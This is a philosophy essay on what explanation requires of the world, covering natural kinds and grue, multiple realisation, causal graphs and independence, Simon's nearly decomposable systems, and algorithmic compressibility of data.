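Lewis also used natural properties in his account of laws. He thought the laws are the generalisations in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. But let *F* be a predicate that applies to everything in a world exactly like ours and to nothing in any other world. "Everything is *F*" is about as simple as a sentence can be, and it implies every truth. Lewis excluded it by requiring the description to use only predicates for natural properties.

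*No Work For a Theory of Universals* (Eddon and Meacham 2015) compares several later versions of Lewis's account that avoid its commitment to natural properties. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender, for example, start with a science's own basic vocabulary and look for the best description in those terms. So an account like Lewis's may not need natural properties, but it does need some restriction on vocabulary.

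Lange connects naturalness with coincidence. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he points out that electromagnetic and nuclear forces both conserve energy. If each did so only because of its own force law, the similarity would be a giant coincidence. If the conservation of energy limits what forces there could have been, it is no coincidence. The emerald example fits this well. An emerald from Colombia and one from Zambia are both green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb much of the light of other colours. A green emerald examined in 1990 and a blue sapphire that nobody sees until 2060 are both grue, but chromium accounts for the emerald's colour, iron and titanium account for the sapphire's, and there is no further reason why both should be grue.

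Lange, however, thinks that properties are natural because of their role in explanations, rather than the reverse. If he is right, the claim that explanation needs natural properties is true but nearly trivial, because "natural" already means something like "useful for explaining". Lewis's claim is more substantial but much harder to check. No experiment done before 2050 will show that green is natural and grue isn't, unless the experimenter already assumes that some other predicates, such as "contains chromium", are projectible. Believers in natural properties have to concede that they rely on the argument from success here, and that the evidence so far would have been the same if grue had been the natural property.

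### Habit and purpose

Goodman himself thought that the difference lies in how people have used the words. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have used it, or other predicates that apply to the same things, to make projections. People have often projected "green" but almost never "grue." When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. Goodman then defined a projectible hypothesis as one that has some support, no counterexamples so far and some cases still untested, and that conflicts only with overridden hypotheses. A newly coined scientific term can inherit entrenchment from related older terms.

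Goodman's rule describes fairly accurately how people choose hypotheses, but it doesn't explain why the choices work. Under the rule, people who have always sorted things by grue and bleen ought to expect newly found emeralds to be blue from 2050. If chromium goes on affecting light as it always has, they will be wrong, however long they have used those words.

A real case comes from medicine, where doctors for centuries used "hysteria" to explain symptoms in women, supposedly caused by disturbances of the womb. Few medical terms were better entrenched, but doctors gave it up because the patients turned out not to have a single disease. Goodman's rule permits this, since a hypothesis with counterexamples is no longer projectible, but then the patients' condition decided the question, rather than doctors' habits.

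In his later work, Goodman denied that there is a ready-made world for a vocabulary to fit. He held that people make worlds by making correct descriptions. But he also thought there were strict limits on which descriptions are correct, and anyone who accepts such limits must concede that usage alone doesn't determine which terms will work in explanations.

The view of John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, is easier to accept. He calls it promiscuous realism. He thinks there are a great many real similarities, that they cut across one another, and that our purposes determine which of them we use to classify things. Khalidi quotes him as holding that folk classifications are as legitimate as scientific ones. Dupré once defended the old practice of counting whales as fish, though he later conceded, with regret, that almost everyone had stopped.

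To explain why a dolphin suckles its young, a biologist groups it with cows and bats, because all three inherited milk production from common ancestors. To explain why it has a streamlined body, she groups it with tuna, because drag puts fast swimmers of any other shape at a disadvantage. Neither grouping is better in general, and no single hierarchy of kinds contains both. Khalidi finds a similar example in John Stuart Mill, who observed that a zoologist sorts fossils into families of animals while a geologist sorts the same fossils by the age of the rock.

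But Dupré also has to concede that although our purposes determine what we ask about the dolphin, they don't determine which grouping answers the question. Khalidi's example is the category of aquarium fish, which contains lionfish but not cod. The category is useful to people who keep fish, but there is nothing to learn about aquarium fish as such except that people like to keep them. Khalidi therefore gives priority to classifications that people introduce to find things out. Believers in natural kinds, in turn, should give up the idea that a single classification is best for all explanations. If both sides make these concessions, their positions are fairly close.

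### Money, jade and tigers

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that the kinds used in explanations don't have to be kinds of physics. If they did, hardly any explanation outside physics would qualify. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In 1965, the United States began to make its quarters from copper and nickel instead of silver. Both were legally worth 25 cents, but as the price of silver rose, the old coins became worth more as metal. People spent the new coins and kept the old ones, and within a few years the silver quarters had almost disappeared from circulation.

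Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of shells, others banknotes, and others a signed cheque, so a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or". To reduce economics to physics in the strict sense that Fodor attacked, one would also need a law connecting monetary exchange with a physical kind, and the law would have to cover every possible exchange, including those in currencies nobody has invented. Fodor thought there was no chance that such a law exists. Philosophers call kinds like monetary exchange multiply realised, because many different physical arrangements can be instances of them.

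Fodor distinguished kinds, such as "monetary exchange", from non-kinds, such as "being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower", by saying that a science's kinds are whatever its laws are about. He admitted that this is circular, since people who disagree about what counts as a kind will also disagree about what counts as a law. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) criticises the further conclusion that physics can't explain what economists or psychologists explain. This section doesn't need that conclusion, because it asks only whether economic kinds can also explain.

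Jaegwon Kim argued in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) that multiply realised kinds are not fit for science. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade, finds them all green, and later learns that every piece was jadeite. She has no reason to think nephrite is green, so her thousand pieces do not support "All jade is green". Kim thought pain would be in the same position if it were one physical state in people and another in octopuses. Studies of human pain would then give us no evidence about pain in octopuses. If the different states had enough in common to support such conclusions, he saw no reason to deny that physical science could describe what they shared.

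Fodor replied that jade is two things with one name, whereas pain could be one thing that different bodies produce in different ways. But he admitted he didn't know why so many different physical arrangements behave alike. Loewer (2009) took the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from the question Fodor used to express this puzzlement.

Kim is right that multiple realisation can stop a kind from projecting, but whether it does depends on the property being projected. Jadeite is about a tenth denser than nephrite, so measurements of one are a poor guide to the density of the other. Toughness does project, because both minerals have interlocking crystals that make them extremely hard to break. This is why carvers can make such thin and intricate objects from either, and why "It didn't shatter because it's jade" is a reasonable explanation. The material of money seldom matters either,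 because people part with whichever currency is worth less to them elsewhere, whether it is shells or metal. A multiply realised kind can therefore explain an outcome if its different forms share whatever produces that outcome.

Richard Boyd based a general account of natural kinds on the observation that many kinds have no defining property. Each of these kinds has a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, though a member can lack several of them. Boyd called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady.

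Biological species are Boyd's best case. Most tigers are orange with black stripes, but a few are white, and a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Few biologists now think that there is a set of traits or genes that all tigers have and nothing else has. Tigers are alike mainly because they interbreed, which keeps the same genes circulating among them. Later defenders of Boyd's account added common descent and the demands of a shared environment. These mechanisms give a zoologist who has studied twenty tigers some reason to expect the next one to be similar. They also allow the species to evolve, since the cluster of traits can change while the mechanisms continue.

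The kind that explains a trait may still be larger than the species. Tigers, domestic cats and cheetahs are all indifferent to sugar because a gene for part of the sweetness receptor broke in an ancestor of all cats. "Because it's a tiger" is a fair explanation of an animal's stripes, but "because it's a cat" is a better explanation of its indifference to sugar. Interbreeding among tigers has little to do with why they share this trait with cheetahs.

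Marc Ereshefsky objects that Boyd's account makes similarity the basis of a species, whereas most biologists who classify organisms go by ancestry when the two conflict. Khalidi replies that the objection is decisive only for those who classify strictly by branching descent, and that some biologists also consider how far the organisms have diverged. Explanations can draw on both similarity and ancestry. Crocodiles look and live more like lizards than birds, but they are more closely related to birds, and each fact helps explain something about them.

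Boyd's account works well for species, but its scope is limited. Its defenders apply it mainly to biology, and Khalidi doubts that it fits every kind even there. Nobody knows of any mechanism that keeps an electron's charge and mass together, yet electrons are as good an example of a natural kind as any. A shared mechanism is one reason why findings about some members of a group can be extended to others, but there may be other reasons.

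### The choice of variables

Woodward's causal account also gives a sensible answer only if the question is already in sensible terms. He requires a relationship that stays invariant under interventions, which rules out the answer that the museum visitor received. If the gemmologist had not examined the stone in 2020, and nobody else ever had, it would still have been green. But if the visitor had asked why the stone is grue, the examination would pass the test. A green emerald that nobody examines before 2050 is bleen, so examining it in time does make a difference to whether it is grue.

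The same thing can happen in a system with nothing odd about it. A lamp is on when its switch is up and off when its switch is down, and the weather outside affects neither. Call the switch *matched* if it is up while it's raining or down while it's dry, and *unmatched* otherwise. There are four possibilities:

| Weather | Switch | Matched? | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Up | Yes | On |
| Rain | Down | No | Off |
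| Dry | Up | No | On |
| Dry | Down | Yes | Off |

The position of the switch has the same effect on the lamp in any weather, but the effect of matching depends on the weather. When it's raining, changing the switch from unmatched to matched turns the lamp on, and when it's dry, the same change turns it off. If it rains half the time and people use the switch without regard to the weather, a complete record of when the switch was matched doesn't help in guessing when the lamp was on.

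Adding the weather can make the rule exact again. The lamp is on if the switch is matched and it's raining, or if the switch is unmatched and it's dry. But this makes the weather look like a cause of the light. If the rain stops and the switch stays matched, the lamp goes out, though the switch stays matched only if somebody flips it just as the rain stops. If the rain stops and nobody touches the switch, the lamp stays on, but in the new terms this takes two effects that cancel exactly every time the weather changes. The change in the weather would put the lamp out, but it also makes the switch unmatched, which turns the lamp back on.

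That is a reason besides familiarity to prefer the ordinary variables. In the new terms, the lamp's independence from the weather is a perpetual coincidence, whereas in the ordinary terms there is no coincidence, because nothing connects the weather with the lamp. Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) recommends, among other things, variables that people can set separately and that have stable relationships with one another.

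These tests would not persuade a determined user of the other vocabulary. When the rain stops, we say the switch has stayed as it was, and he says it has changed from matched to unmatched. We can point out that a hand has to move to keep it matched, but he can redescribe hands too. As with "grue" and "green", logic alone cannot stop him. But he has to keep inventing new terms for everything that touches the switch, which most of us would take as a sign that he started with the wrong ones.

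A good variable can mix different things. The Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict how a fluid will flow, is the fluid's density times its speed times the size of the object or pipe, divided by the fluid's viscosity. This formula looks at least as contrived as "matched", yet water in a narrow pipe and oil in a wide one flow in similar patterns if their Reynolds numbers are the same. We couldn't predict this from speed or size alone. Lange cites the Reynolds number as a property that is natural because of what it helps to explain.

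### Degrees of naturalness

Lewis thought that naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic might not be perfectly natural, but it is more natural than being grue, because metallic things share closely related properties. He later proposed that a property is less natural the longer its definition would be in perfectly natural terms, which he expected physics to supply. By that measure, money is very unnatural, since nobody could begin to write such a definition, but people explain the disappearance of silver quarters perfectly well in terms of money. The length of a property's definition in physical terms is therefore the wrong measure of whether it can be used in explanations.

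A better measure of a grouping's naturalness is how many different outcomes it helps to explain, and over how wide a range of conditions. Copper does very well, since samples from anywhere have the same density, melting point and conductivity. Tigers do fairly well. Jade helps to explain toughness but not density, and the category of aquarium fish helps to explain almost nothing. Measured this way, naturalness comes in degrees and can also depend on the question.

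An explanation of one particular outcome needs only terms that pick out something the outcome depends on, and a dependence that holds, in those terms, for the cases being compared. The terms needn't be useful for any other question, belong to physics, or form part of a single correct classification. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, describes the philosophical tradition of theorising about natural kinds as in disarray and unlikely to recover. That doesn't threaten explanation if these conditions are all it needs. Explanation still requires something of the world, because whichever terms people choose, they can't choose whether those terms will have stable relationships.

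Explanations may not need kinds of *object* in order to exist. Imagine a world where every spring has its own rule. One pulls back in proportion to the stretch, another in proportion to the square of the stretch, and nothing about their appearance or material shows which is which. The force of each spring would still depend on how far someone had stretched it, so there would be an explanation for why a particular spring pulled with 4 newtons. But people could learn nothing about one spring from experiments on another, and if a spring broke the first time anyone stretched it, they would never find out why it had pulled as it did. The lack of kinds would prevent people from discovering explanations that nevertheless exist. Each spring would still have to follow the same rule from one day to the next, so even in this world some things must be alike.

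## Whether some things must be independent of others

In the imaginary world where every spring has its own rule, people can at least stretch one spring and leave the others alone. Now imagine a world where all springs obey Hooke's law, but nobody can stretch one without also stretching the rest, warming the room and raising the air pressure. Whenever someone stretches a spring, a bell rings. The cause may be one of the springs, the warmth or the pressure. No experiment in that world could show why the bell rings, even though everything there follows laws.

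In 1913, Bertrand Russell argued that mature physics has no place for causes. Newton's laws relate the whole state of a system at one time to its whole state at another, and a physicist can use them to calculate the past from the future as easily as the future from the past. Nancy Cartwright answered that people can't do without causes when they want to bring something about. Ismael's *Causation in a Physical World* illustrates Cartwright's point with smoking, which causes both bad breath and cancer. It may follow from the laws of physics that people with bad breath get cancer more often, but using mouthwash won't lower their risk of cancer.

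Ismael argues that we can learn from laws about the whole world which complete histories are possible, but not what would happen if someone disconnected one variable from its past causes and let it vary. People can find that out only because the world has components that they can isolate and study. Weinberger and colleagues agree that a law linking X to Y is not enough to make X a cause of Y. They list the features of the world that make causal reasoning possible, which they call its "worldly infrastructure". Each of the main features is a kind of independence.

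### Why causal graphs need independence

Researchers often draw causal hypotheses as graphs, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. The hypothesis about smoking is:

bad breath ← smoking → cancer

Two principles connect such graphs with data. According to the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. So among people who smoke equally heavily, those with bad breath should get cancer no more often than the rest. The condition applies only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. The causal faithfulness condition adds the converse, that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. So if bad breath did cause some cancers, the two should be correlated even among people who smoke equally heavily.

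Suppose an agronomist records the fertiliser, rainfall and harvest on many farms. Fertiliser and rainfall turn out to be independent of each other, but each is correlated with the harvest. There are 25 possible graphs for three variables, and together the two conditions leave only one of them:

fertiliser → harvest ← rainfall

The data have settled even the direction of the arrows. If the harvest had caused both of the other variables, or had stood between them in a chain, fertiliser and rainfall would have been correlated. Other patterns in the data leave more graphs standing:

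| Independence in the data | Graphs left by the Markov condition | Graphs left when we add faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only between fertiliser and rainfall | 7 | 1 |
| Only between bad breath and cancer, among people who smoke equally | 9 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 6 |

The six graphs in the bottom row are fully connected, meaning they have an arrow between every two variables. A fully connected graph implies no independence, so it satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data. Faithfulness normally rules these graphs out, but only when the data contain some independence. If every two variables are correlated, whatever we hold fixed, all six graphs remain possible. Fertiliser affects the harvest in three of them, and the harvest affects the fertiliser in the other three. With ten variables, there would be 3,628,800 such graphs. Knowing the order in which the variables occurred would settle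 the directions, but in a world without independence we could never rule out that some unmeasured common cause had produced the correlation.

Faithfulness is a working assumption, not a general truth. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes a man whose exercise makes him hungrier, so that he eats back exactly the calories he has burned. Exercise then affects his calorie balance in two ways that cancel, and the two are uncorrelated in the data. (Anyone who describes the lamp by whether its switch is "matched" to the weather must accept a cancellation of this kind.) Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation is extremely improbable, because the strengths of the separate effects would have to match perfectly. That is a good reply when the strengths are unrelated, but a body that regulates its own weight might make them match.

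### Five kinds of independence

The agronomist relied on statistical independence, the simplest feature on the list. A coin toss is independent of the previous toss, the temperature, share prices and patients' health, so a doctor can toss coins to decide which patients receive a drug. Patients who were going to recover anyway are then equally likely to be in either group. If clearly more of the treated patients recover, she can conclude that the drug helped. Nobody could run such a trial if every coin, die and random-number generator were correlated with people's health.

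The coin lets the doctor intervene, changing whether a patient takes the drug without changing anything else that affects recovery. Weinberger and colleagues list the possibility of interventions separately because not every intervention needs a source of chance. The hot bath that sets the temperature of the sealed gas is one example, and a gene variant common in East Asia is another. The variant makes people flush and feel ill when they drink. Men who have it drink less, and on average they have lower blood pressure. Parents pass on the variant largely independently of their other genes and of how their children will live, so epidemiologists infer that alcohol raises blood pressure. The inference would fail if the variant also affected blood pressure by some other route.

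A system is modular to the extent that one causal relationship in it can change while the others stay the same. Weinberger and colleagues use the example of two coupled springs. Suppose the springs hang end to end, with stiffnesses of 200 and 300 newtons per metre, and carry a load of 6 newtons. The upper one stretches by 3 centimetres and the lower one by 2, for a total of 5. If someone heats the upper spring until its stiffness falls to 150, it stretches by 4 centimetres, and the total rises to 6. We can predict this and attribute the extra centimetre to the upper spring because the lower spring's stiffness hasn't changed. If heating either spring also altered the other, we would have to measure both again after every change.

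Causes are also usually independent of the mechanisms that link them to their effects. For example, a weather service might have 50 stations at sea level and 50 in the mountains, and one day 40 of the low stations and 10 of the high ones might be warm. A mountain station would then have a 20 per cent chance of being warm, and 20 per cent of the warm stations would be in the mountains. If the service had another 100 mountain stations, the chance that a mountain station is warm would still be 20 per cent, since building stations doesn't affect the air. But there would be 40 warm stations at sea level and 30 in the mountains, so the mountains' share of the warm stations would rise from 20 to 43 per cent. The relationship that stays the same runs from altitude to temperature, which is evidence that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round.

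This helps determine the causal direction between two correlated variables when the Markov and faithfulness conditions allow an arrow either way. Machine learning researchers have developed methods that look for the same kind of independence in a single dataset, using further assumptions about the form of the relationship. Weinberger and colleagues report that these methods perform well above chance on pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature.

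The last feature is realization independence, which means that a large-scale relationship holds across many different small-scale arrangements. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff imagined that engineers needed the theory of quarks to model a bulldozer. The right model would then depend on minute details that nobody could ever connect with what the bulldozer does, and there could be no science of bulldozers. In fact, opening the throttle has the same effect however the bulldozer's quarks are arranged, so an engineer can treat the throttle as a cause. Total cholesterol lacks this independence. A doctor could raise it by raising either of two main kinds of cholesterol, which are associated with very different risks of heart disease, so there is no single answer to what would happen if a patient's total were ten points higher.

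Some of these features matter mainly for discovering explanations, while others help determine whether an explanation in given terms exists. Without coins or anything like them, the drug in the trial might still cure people, but doctors would have a much harder time finding out. When realization independence fails, as with cholesterol, there may be no fact to discover about the large-scale variable, and researchers have to look for the explanation at a smaller scale.

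### Why so much is independent

Weinberger and colleagues only partly explain why the world has these features, and they expect the explanation to differ between kinds of system. Part of the reason is that forces weaken with distance. The two nuclear forces hardly reach beyond the atomic nucleus. Electrical forces reach much further, but ordinary objects contain almost equal amounts of positive and negative charge, so at a distance they barely push or pull one another. Gravity doesn't cancel out in this way, but it is very weak. The Earth attracts a pedestrian nearly four billion times more strongly than a one-tonne car five metres away does. Most things can therefore change without noticeably affecting most other things.

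A system's surroundings also tend to weaken correlations within it. When two gas molecules collide, their motions become correlated. But in ordinary air each molecule then hits others billions of times a second, so the correlation soon disappears for all practical purposes. Interactions with the environment similarly affect entangled quantum particles, whose correlations quickly become impossible to measure.

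The explanation of the gas already assumes some independence, because later collisions erase a correlation only if they are independent of it. If we could reverse the motion of every molecule in a gas that had just spread through a room, the gas would return to its bottle. The molecules would obey the same laws of mechanics, but their motions would be coordinated in advance. Weinberger and colleagues say that systems of this sort seem to defy causal description, and they accept that independence depends partly on how things started. Ismael describes several proposals about what that start must have been like, including one on which the initial state was random in its microscopic details. If something like this is right, causal explanation depends on a fact about the early universe that the laws of motion alone don't guarantee.

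Natural selection can favour modularity, because a mutation that improves a bird's beak is more likely to spread if it doesn't also deform the wings.

Feedback is another source of independence. Baking at noon warms the kitchen, but if a thermostat then turns down the heating, the temperature that evening doesn't depend on whether anybody baked. Weinberger points out that this is a failure of faithfulness, since a chain of causes leads from the oven to the evening's temperature without producing a correlation between them. He thinks such failures help causal reasoning more than they harm it. They help explain how things that affect one another from minute to minute can be independent over a day.

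### Simon's insulated rooms

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each subsystem affect one another much more strongly than the subsystems affect each other. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

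Suppose two rooms, A and B, have two cubicles each, which stand in a row in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. The table shows how many degrees one cubicle warms or cools in an hour for each degree of difference between it and another cubicle.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.4 | – | 0.02 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.02 | – | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | – |

The large numbers form one block for each room, and the only number connecting the blocks is small. If the cubicles start at 28, 20, 14 and 10 degrees, after three hours they are at about 23.9, 23.6, 12.4 and 12.1. Each room has nearly settled at its own average, and very little heat has passed between the rooms. After a week, all four cubicles are within a quarter of a degree of 18.

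Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. If B1 and B2 had started at 4 and 20 degrees instead of 14 and 10, which have the same average, the average temperature of room A would have differed by less than an eighth of a degree at any time. So an explanation of why room A is at nearly 24 degrees after three hours can leave out room B. An explanation of why room A has cooled after a day has to include how warm room B was, but not how the warmth was divided between its cubicles.

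According to Simon, only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but such systems are common in nature. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. One man's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever a customer telephones. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses very little work when the telephone rings. If each man has a one per cent chance of a call as he adds each part, the first takes about 2,000 times as long as the second to finish a watch. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Complex things that can form from stable smaller units should likewise appear far sooner than those that can't, so most of the complex things we find should be of that kind.

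Simon also wrote that complex systems without this structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding." To predict what such a system will do, we would have to follow the interactions of its smallest parts in more detail than anyone could remember or compute. The world may therefore look nearly decomposable partly because people overlook whatever isn't. Simon didn't try to settle how much this explains, though he thought his argument about evolution was at least half the truth.

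### Systems that may lack the structure

Sandra Mitchell describes a hypothetical network of genes in which disabling any one of them changes the causal relationships throughout the network. Geneticists often find out what a gene does by disabling it and seeing what goes wrong. In Mitchell's network, what went wrong would depend as much on the changed relationships as on the missing gene, and disabling a second gene would change the relationships again. Weinberger and colleagues say that some real networks may behave like this. They think that if the reorganisation were extensive enough, it would be an open question whether it made sense to speak of *the* causal structure of the network at that level of description.

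Milder versions do occur in zebrafish. When researchers disable certain genes, related genes become more active and the fish develop almost normally. Someone who saw only those fish might conclude that the disabled gene had done nothing. But in many other studies of gene networks, researchers have assumed modularity and found good evidence for it. Mitchell's network is therefore a reason to test the assumption in each case rather than abandon it.

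General relativity poses other obstacles to intervening besides the difficulty of altering matter separately from the geometry of spacetime. Einstein's equations have more than one solution for empty space, so there may be no single answer to what a region would have been like without its matter. The equations also impose constraints across whole regions, which makes it difficult to change one place and leave the rest as it was. Weinberger and colleagues conclude that systems missing enough of the features have no straightforward causal explanation.

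They may still have another kind of explanation. Physicists can calculate that Mercury's drift in each orbit would double if the Sun were twice as heavy and the orbit were the same size. They can do this by comparing two complete solutions of the equations, without saying how anyone could double the Sun's mass within one of them. Causal explanation therefore seems to require independence, but perhaps not every kind of explanation does.

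### What the success of causal methods shows

Simon's worry about overlooked systems also applies to inferring these kinds of independence from the success of causal methods. If researchers mostly study systems on which their methods work, the methods' success is weak evidence about other systems. Weinberger and colleagues can accept this, because they claim that the features are common, not that every system has them.

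The successes might also be illusory, if later science overturns causal claims as it overturned the theory of the ether. Weinberger and colleagues answer that claims about interventions commit us to very little. "Aspirin relieves headaches" implies that headaches respond when people take aspirin, but nothing about what aspirin is made of or how it acts on the body. Almost any discovery in chemistry or physiology would have been consistent with it.

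When a claim of this kind turns out to be false, the experiment was usually flawed, and other researchers can find the flaw by checking or repeating the work. But physicists who experimented with cathode rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 could not have known that X-rays might be affecting their results. Still, Weinberger and colleagues are right that such cases give us little reason to doubt that aspirin works.

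This reply defends the first premise of the argument, that people do find causes, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have found them another way. The success of randomised trials is excellent evidence that coin tosses are independent of patients' health, because the trials would otherwise give misleading results. It is much weaker evidence that creatures with quite different methods could not find causes without such independence.

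### Whether approximate independence is too cheap

Hardly anything is perfectly independent of anything else. Over a century, farming affects the climate, so harvests have some influence on rainfall. The positions of the atoms in a coffee cup depend, too slightly to measure, on where its owner is sitting, because her body's gravity pulls on them. If "independent" means only "nearly independent, at a scale we are free to choose", a critic may say that independence is no requirement at all, since every system would meet it at a short enough timescale. Hardly anything affects anything else within a millionth of a second.

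Weinberger and colleagues reply that independence at a particular scale is still a fact about the world. An agronomist who treats rainfall as independent of the harvest over five years is right only if the harvest has a negligible influence on rainfall over that period. She could not distinguish what is independent from what is not if everything influenced everything else equally at every scale.

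Changing the walls of Simon's building shows what this rules out. Suppose every cubicle exchanged heat equally with each of the other three, at a rate of 0.2. Temperatures that started at 28, 20, 14 and 10 degrees would be 20, 18.4, 17.2 and 16.4 after one hour, and all within a tenth of a degree of 18 after three. Over the first few seconds, each cubicle would be almost independent of the others, but only because almost nothing had happened yet. Room A would never settle down before room B affected it. This building therefore fails the requirement that, at some scale, some influences have had their effect while others are still negligible.

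Weinberger argues in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that the parts of a complex system can be highly dependent on one another in the long run but nearly independent over shorter periods. This is a reply to philosophers who argue that some complex systems cannot be explained causally because their parts are too dependent on one another. Anyone who makes that argument about a system should therefore say over what period its parts are so dependent.

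Even the evenly mixed building can be explained. We could put a heater in one cubicle and see how the others responded, and the result would be simple because every pair of cubicles exchanges heat at the same rate. If there were thousands of cubicles and a different, strong rate for every pair, the temperature of each cubicle would still depend on the others in a definite way. An explanation would therefore exist, but it would have to mention every cubicle, and nobody could follow it. In this respect, near-decomposability is necessary for us to understand a system.

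The bell in the world of linked springs is a more serious problem. To find out why it rings, people would need something that changed one possible cause without changing the others, and nothing in that world does that. The ringing could still have an explanation, but only if there is a definite answer to whether the bell would have rung had one spring stayed slack while everything else went on as before.

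## Whether the world must be simpler than its full description

If each pair of cubicles in a building exchanges heat at its own rate, describing the heat exchange among a thousand cubicles takes 499,500 numbers. If all pairs share the same rate, one number is enough. Only the uniform building can be described much more briefly than by listing every rate. Some philosophers and many scientists believe that explaining something means finding such a short description. If they are right, people can explain the world only to the extent that it is simpler than a complete record of it.

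### Few patterns for many facts

In philosophy, this idea belongs to the unification account of explanation. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman argued that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. For example, the molecular account of gases replaced several separate laws with a few assumptions about mechanics.

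Friedman needed a way to count independent facts, since anyone can join three laws with "and" and call the result one law. Kitcher objected that Friedman's counting rule would disqualify many good explanations that combine several laws. In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. The best set derives the most facts from the fewest patterns, provided that the instructions leave little freedom in filling the blanks. Without this restriction, one pattern could derive every fact: "God wanted it to be the case that ___, and whatever God wants happens, so ___."

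On either version, there must be few patterns to find. If every fact needed a pattern of its own, nobody could unify anything.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a way to measure how strongly a hypothesis connects separate observations. They compare the probability that the hypothesis gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one alone. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with an even chance of each, and it lands heads ten times. Each head alone had a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/1,024. The ten heads together also had a probability of 1/2, which is 512 times as high. Since 512 is 2⁹, the hypothesis connects the tosses by 9 bits. The hypothesis that the coin is ordinary connects them by 0 bits.

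Counting in bits also deals with the two troublesome cases. Joining three laws with "and" doesn't shorten them. The pattern about God saves no bits, because its blank has to contain the whole fact.

### Counting short programs

The algorithmic complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that prints "01" half a million times is very short, though its output has a million digits. A few lines of code can also calculate the first million binary digits of pi, even though they look random. If a string has no structure, the shortest program contains the whole string and an instruction to print it.

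The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, since a fixed translator can convert programs from one language to another. Tricks like Lewis's predicate *F*, which packed every truth into one short sentence, fail for the same reason. Someone could invent a language in which a single letter prints the entire history of the world, but the translator for that language would have to contain the history.

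Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. The lecture notes *Randomness and Algorithmic Information* reach this result by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one of them by more than *c* bits, a program must itself have fewer than *n* − *c* bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1.

Each program outputs at most one string, so the share of *n*-bit strings that can be shortened by more than *c* bits is less than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ divided by 2ⁿ, or one in 2ᶜ. With *c* = 20, that is less than one in a million. The length of the strings doesn't matter. Of all strings a billion bits long, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits.

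If a world's history is written as a string of bits, and every string is equally likely, the shortest description of that world will almost certainly be about as long as the history itself. Any inhabitants would find no genuine laws, and a regular past would not help them predict what came next. Even if the first billion bits had happened to alternate between 0 and 1, the chance that the next 20 would continue the pattern would be about one in a million.

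The calculation treats every history as equally likely, which nobody has a good reason to believe, so it doesn't show that our own world is an incredible fluke. Hamzi and Dingle (2024) describe studies of input-output systems in which simple outputs are generally more probable than complicated ones. If someone fed random programs to a computer instead of writing down random bits, a string of a million 0s would turn up far more often, because a very short program prints it. But the counting argument does show that we shouldn't expect regularity without some constraint. If explanation needs few patterns, it needs a world constrained by laws, initial conditions or both.

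### Noise in real data

Our world may seem to fail the test as well. McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, claimed that real measurement results are incompressible. Every reading depends partly on what he calls perturbations, such as dirt, friction and vibration, which follow no pattern. One of his examples is Johann Balmer's 1880s formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, which agreed with Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister thought this agreement impressive but denied that the formula compressed the data, because a program that computes the formula doesn't output the measured numbers.

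Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied in 2005 that statisticians compress such data all the time, in fields from protein structure to the behaviour of people who get lost. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, explains their method, in which the program contains a formula followed by a list of the small differences between the formula and the readings.

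Suppose a physicist warms the sealed gas in a thousand equal steps and records the pressure each time as a five-digit number. Printing the list takes about 16,600 bits. If *PV = kT* gives every reading to within two units in the last digit, each correction is one of only five numbers, and all the corrections together take about 2,300 bits. Even with a few hundred more for the formula and its constants, the program is less than a fifth as long as the list. (With very few readings, the saving might not cover the cost of stating the formula. Balmer started from four wavelengths.)

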